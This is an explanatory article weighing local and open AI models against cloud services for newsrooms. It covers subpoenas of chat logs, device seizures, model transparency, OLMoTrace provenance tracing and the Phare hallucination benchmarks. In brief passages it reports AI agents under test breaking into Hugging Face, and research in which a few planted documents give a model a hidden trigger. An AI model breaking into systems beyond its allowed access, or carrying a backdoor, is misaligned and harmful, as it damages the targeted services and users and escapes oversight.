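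Chats that users never delete are easier to obtain. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, months before the retention order, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, so it had these chats regardless of that order. The company said it was removing names and other identifying details, and that only the plaintiffs' lawyers and technical consultants would see the chats. Business customers were not affected.

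The plaintiffs in that case wanted evidence about copyright, not about anyone's sources. Someone trying to identify a leaker would ask for one reporter's account. The Howard Center's *Could journalists' AI prompts be subpoenaed?*, an interview with the media lawyer David Bodney, points out that the subject of an investigation could ask a court to make an AI company turn over the reporter's prompts, including uploaded files. Investigators may not even need the reporter's name. Bradshaw mentions an October 2025 warrant to identify the person who had typed a particular prompt.

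Such requests are still rare. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 cases, according to the transparency report that Bradshaw cites. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. But these figures leave out private lawsuits, and a reporter investigating the government is more likely than most users to attract a request.

The terms of service may also influence a court's decision. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) describes a ruling that a client had given up confidentiality by using an AI tool whose terms said submissions were not confidential. *A Closer Look* suggests that using a business tool that kept inputs confidential might have changed the result. The case concerned attorney-client privilege, which differs from the law protecting journalists' sources, but a newsroom would be unwise to rely on a service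 with similar terms.

### The reporter's own laptop

Keeping everything on one computer makes that computer a target. On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson as part of an investigation into a government contractor accused of illegally keeping classified material. They took her phone, two laptops, a voice recorder, a hard drive and a watch, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). Agents also used her finger to unlock a MacBook owned by the Post, which gave them access to all its data, as CJR's *Was the FBI Raid on a Washington Post Reporter’s Home* reported from a court filing. If she had transcribed an interview on that machine with Whisper Web, the agents would have had the transcript even if the disk was encrypted, because her fingerprint unlocked it.

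However, Natanson knew about the search as it happened, and she and the Post could go to court. Within a week, a judge barred the government from searching the devices. In February he ruled that the court would search them itself, and he compared a search by the government's own team to leaving a fox in charge of the henhouse. Tameez (2026), in *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records*, reported another defeat for the Justice Department in November, in a national security leak investigation.

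A journalist who uses cloud accounts may learn of a search too late to stop it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ’s secret search of journalist’s accounts omitted press law* describes a lawsuit by Tim Burke, a journalist whose Google and Twitter accounts the government secretly searched, obtaining months of emails, messages and files. When a reporter works locally, investigators can still seize the files, but they usually have to come to the reporter, who can then object. Daudens doesn't make this argument, but it may be the best one for local models.

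Local transcription doesn't protect a recording from malware on the laptop, which can copy the file before Whisper Web opens it. Small newsrooms are especially vulnerable because they may have nobody to install updates, encrypt disks or check who has the passwords, while a large cloud company has a security team. For an office with one shared, unencrypted laptop, a well-run cloud service might be a safer place to store files. But it wouldn't be much safer for transcription, because the recording usually passes through the same laptop first, and uploading it adds another place it could be stolen from.

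Cloud services also have security problems. The Freedom of the Press Foundation found that Otter and Rev offered every user two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, but that Descript and Trint relied on outside sign-on systems for it. AI companies are targets too. The evaluator METR reported that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

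### Deciding what has to stay local

People who don't work for a company that distributes local models also support using them. Ben Werdmuller, commenting on *Forget ChatGPT*, a Nature article about scientists who run small models on their laptops, wrote that ProPublica had the same privacy needs. He argued that unless its journalists are working with public data, they shouldn't use hosted services that might leak identifying information about sources. He expected local models to be "a huge part of the future" there. By May 2026, Dataharvest (2026), a European conference for investigative journalists, was offering an introductory workshop on running language models locally for sensitive documents.

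Werdmuller's rule is easy to remember, but it applies equally to an embargoed press release and an interview with a nurse who is a whistleblower, since neither is public. Bradshaw's test distinguishes between them by asking how much information the model already has about the subject, how bad disclosure would be, who or what besides the model could get access, and whether there is a safer way to do the job. The press release will be public within days, so a leak would cause little more than embarrassment. The nurse could lose her job, almost nothing about her is online, and a free local tool can transcribe the interview, so the reporter has no good reason to upload the recording.

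The choice is harder when the local model is much worse, as it may be at finding connections across thousands of leaked documents. Bradshaw notes that local models are also usually slower. A newsroom could sort the documents locally and send only those that don't identify anyone to a host. It could also describe a document to a chatbot, without uploading it, and ask how to analyse it.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation is stricter than Daudens about recordings that could put people at risk in the wrong hands. It recommends not transcribing them at all. If a reporter needs a transcript anyway, it suggests asking the editor for a later deadline or for help typing it out by hand.

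## Inspecting how a model works

When the Reuters Institute asked Daudens which ethical principles should guide newsrooms, he named openness, transparency and accountability as the core values. He said newsrooms always have to ask how the developer built the model, on what data, and what biases could result. Downloading the weights only partly answers these questions. A reporter who runs Whisper on a laptop knows where the recording is, but not what data the model was trained on or whose speech it tends to transcribe wrongly.

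### What each release allows

| The developer publishes | What a newsroom can do | What it still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | Read the maker's own account of the model's training, tests and biases | Whether the account is complete |
| The weights | Test a fixed copy, fine-tune it, and study its internal calculations | What the model learned from |
| The weights, training data and code | Search the data, check how the developer selected it, and look for the source of a passage | Exactly which documents caused an answer |

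Makers of closed models publish documents much like model cards, so having a card does not by itself give open models an advantage. Daudens said Hugging Face encourages developers to cover funding, evaluation and environmental impact in their cards. Developers can still leave out anything unflattering, since Hugging Face only encourages these disclosures.

A newsroom that has a model's weights can check more for itself. An editor could submit the same reader comment under two different names and see whether the model flags one more often for moderation. But nobody can find a bias just by reading the weights. CNIL's *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the French data protection authority, concludes that publishing the weights is not enough. Outsiders also need the training data, to judge whether it is representative, and a record of how the developer collected,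 labelled and cleaned it. If the model treats the two names differently, only the training data could show whether one of them appeared mostly in crime reports.

Most developers of open-weight models don't publish that data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documents of 41 models against 24 criteria about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, met three. OLMo 3, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), met 17. The 27 open-weight models averaged about 5, and the 14 fully open ones about 16. Only one of the 27 adequately named its largest public data sources. The gap is partly due to the definitions, because a fully open model must have public data and code, which also earn points. Still, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, which are close to models Daudens has promoted, scored only 5 and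 4.

Some companies that release open models disclose less about them than their closed competitors do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, from training data to social impact. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40. IBM, which also releases open models, scored 95.

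Users have also moved towards models that reveal less. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with available training data accounted for 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Newsrooms that insist on full disclosure have few models to choose from, and these are not the most capable. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, quoted Ai2's claim that its model was "narrowing the gap" with open-weight models of similar size, such as Qwen 3 32B. Ai2's newest fully open models, released on November 30, 2026, have at most 2.7 billion parameters. In *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2 presents them as a way for researchers to study how models learn.

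### OLMoTrace

Daudens's strongest example of inspection is OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in April 2025. It highlights passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. After trying it with questions about Céline Dion, Daudens wrote that he could instantly verify the model's claims against original sources and, when it made something up, see why.

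The tool starts work after the model has finished its answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The tool finds the longest word-for-word matches between the answer and the training data. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or include part of a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the word fragments in a passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results. Four fragments that each make up a thousandth of the training data score 0.001⁴, or one in a trillion, so long passages with rare words come first. From a typical answer of 458 fragments, it keeps 23 passages.
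3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording resembles the question and answer.

The largest model the tool supported at launch, a version of OLMo 2, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion word fragments. Reading all of this text for every answer would take too long, so Ai2 sorted every position in it alphabetically by the words that follow. The tool can then find a phrase in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In a trial on 98 conversations, the tool took an average of 4.5 seconds per answer to find the matches and fetch the documents.

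A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from the document shown. The same phrase may occur in many other documents, or the model may have assembled it from common words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. Ai2 went further in its launch statement, promoting the tool for fact-checking and for understanding hallucinations. Daudens's post is closer to that statement than to the paper.

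A trace can sometimes help explain a mistake. Jiacheng Liu, who led the project, told GeekWire that some of the model's mistakes come from errors in its training documents. But when Willison asked OLMo 3 for a short biography of himself, it wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic, both false. None of the documents he saw in OLMoTrace were about him. One described another man and matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", so the tool may have found the source of that stock phrase, but it didn't find the source of the false claims.

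OLMoTrace also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming variables and functions in computer code. On passages of more than 15 fragments, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. A model that paraphrases a news report would break up the matches in much the same way, although prose is different from code.

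Even a correct trace doesn't show that a claim is true. In one example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo generated the claim that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found web pages with the same words. A reporter can open the original page and judge whether to trust it, but an ordinary web search would let them do the same and also find newer pages. Daudens seems to have seen the problem, because he ended his post by warning readers to "never use a chatbot as a knowledge base" and to connect it to the internet instead. A connected chatbot, whether its model is open or closed, can find documents first and then write from them, so its links are at least meant to support the answer.

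Open training data is more useful for investigating the model itself. Anthropic had traced the internal calculations its model Claude uses to add 36 and 59. Ai2's researchers searched their own training data and found the same sum, with its answer, several times. Claude's training data may include it too, since many models learn from similar texts. A reporter writing about whether AI can reason would want to know that.

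### Phare

A newsroom can also judge a model by its answers, without the training data or the weights. Soon after his post on OLMoTrace, Daudens recommended Phare, a set of tests from Giskard, a company that sells AI testing. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance helped fund Phare.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open and closed models in English, French and Spanish. The researchers collected material from reference works, news outlets, satirical sites and forums, turned it into questions, and reviewed these by hand. Three AI models then voted on whether each answer was accurate, and people checked about 100 of the verdicts for each type of test. One question asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. The researchers' example of a bad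 answer named Italy and described a nonexistent confidential agreement between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni to send the Carabinieri.

The researchers also varied how sure the user sounded. When a false claim began with "I firmly believe that" instead of "Could it be true that", ten of the 17 models became significantly worse at rejecting it, by up to 15%. Daudens gave the figure as a flat 15%, as if it applied to all of them. Both open and closed models were affected, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, while the Llama models, which are open, and the Claude models, which are closed, showed no significant effect.

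Instructions to be brief made 11 of the models up to 20% worse at resisting misinformation. Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that this is because a good rebuttal takes space. A reporter checking a rumour should therefore ask about it neutrally and allow a long answer. But the questions with false premises came without any source text, so the result doesn't show that a model makes more mistakes when an editor gives it an article to shorten.

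Giskard published a second edition of its benchmark in December 2025, adding reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that flagship models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting a false claim when a user stated it outright, but no better when a question took it for granted. The new edition also weakened a finding Daudens had passed on, that the models users like best are not necessarily factual. This time, highly rated models tended to be more factual, though they were hardly better at resisting misinformation. Developers have since replaced the models in both editions.

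Results also depend heavily on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a benchmark in which the hallucination rates of 26 top models ranged from 22% to 94%. A newsroom learns more by testing a model on the job it wants done, provided it checks enough examples. If an editor finds errors in five of 100 summaries, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

### What testing the answers misses

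A model can do well on a published test because it saw the questions during training. Anyone can download Phare's public questions, but Giskard calculates its leaderboard scores from a private set, presumably for this reason. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. With a fully open model, a researcher can search the training data for the test questions.

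Tests can also miss a fault that none of their questions trigger. Willison pointed to research by Anthropic in which 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make a model misbehave whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. Ordinary questions would be unlikely to expose this. Researchers with access to the training data could look for the documents, but they would need some idea of what to search for.

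The most practical problem for a newsroom is that a test result applies only to the model version that was tested. Berenstein recommends continued monitoring as models change, but the owner of a closed model may change it without telling anyone. A saved copy of an open-weight model stays the same.

This matters most when a newsroom publishes findings that depend on a model. Daudens once used AI Sheets, a Hugging Face tool, to classify a politician's entire expense report in seconds. If a newspaper published a total based on such work, the politician might dispute it a year later. The newspaper could repeat the analysis if it had kept the model's weights, software, instructions and settings, and had turned off randomness in the model's word choice. Small differences between computers might still change a few results. Some closed services offer dated versions of their models so that customers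 can repeat earlier work, but only until the provider retires those versions.

The newsroom needs to keep the exact file it used, because many people run copies compressed by someone other than the developer. Compression rounds off the weights and can change the answers, so a good result for the original may not hold for the version on a reporter's laptop. Longpre and colleagues found that one supplier of compressed copies, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. It prepares models for LM Studio, the program Daudens uses.

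An old copy of a model also keeps its faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can't make users update. A newsroom could keep the old copy to check published work and use a newer model for everything else.

### Who would do the work

A reporter in a newsroom without a developer could still read a model card, try OLMoTrace in a browser or check a hundred summaries. Running Phare takes only a few commands, but somebody has to understand the results. Studying a model's internal calculations or auditing trillions of words of training data requires specialists, and few news organisations employ any.

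Most newsrooms will therefore benefit from openness only if someone else inspects the models. CNIL expects regulators to find open models and data particularly useful, because the EU's AI Act doesn't give them such access by default. It adds that openness could help people harmed by a faulty system prove what went wrong. Outsiders can test closed models too, as Giskard does, but they need the company's cooperation to inspect how those models work. An auditor can inspect a fully open model without permission, and a second auditor can repeat the work.

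But publishing the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (2026) reports a top rating from Nextcloud, a collaboration platform that Germany's federal government uses. Nextcloud gives this rating to models whose code, weights and training data are public. A newsroom can learn from the rating that outsiders can inspect OLMo 3, but not whether they have done so or how accurate the model is.

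Outside auditors are also unlikely to test a model on the names of a town's councillors or the accents of its residents. A local newsroom has to check those itself by comparing some transcripts with the recordings, which is just as easy with a closed service as with Whisper.
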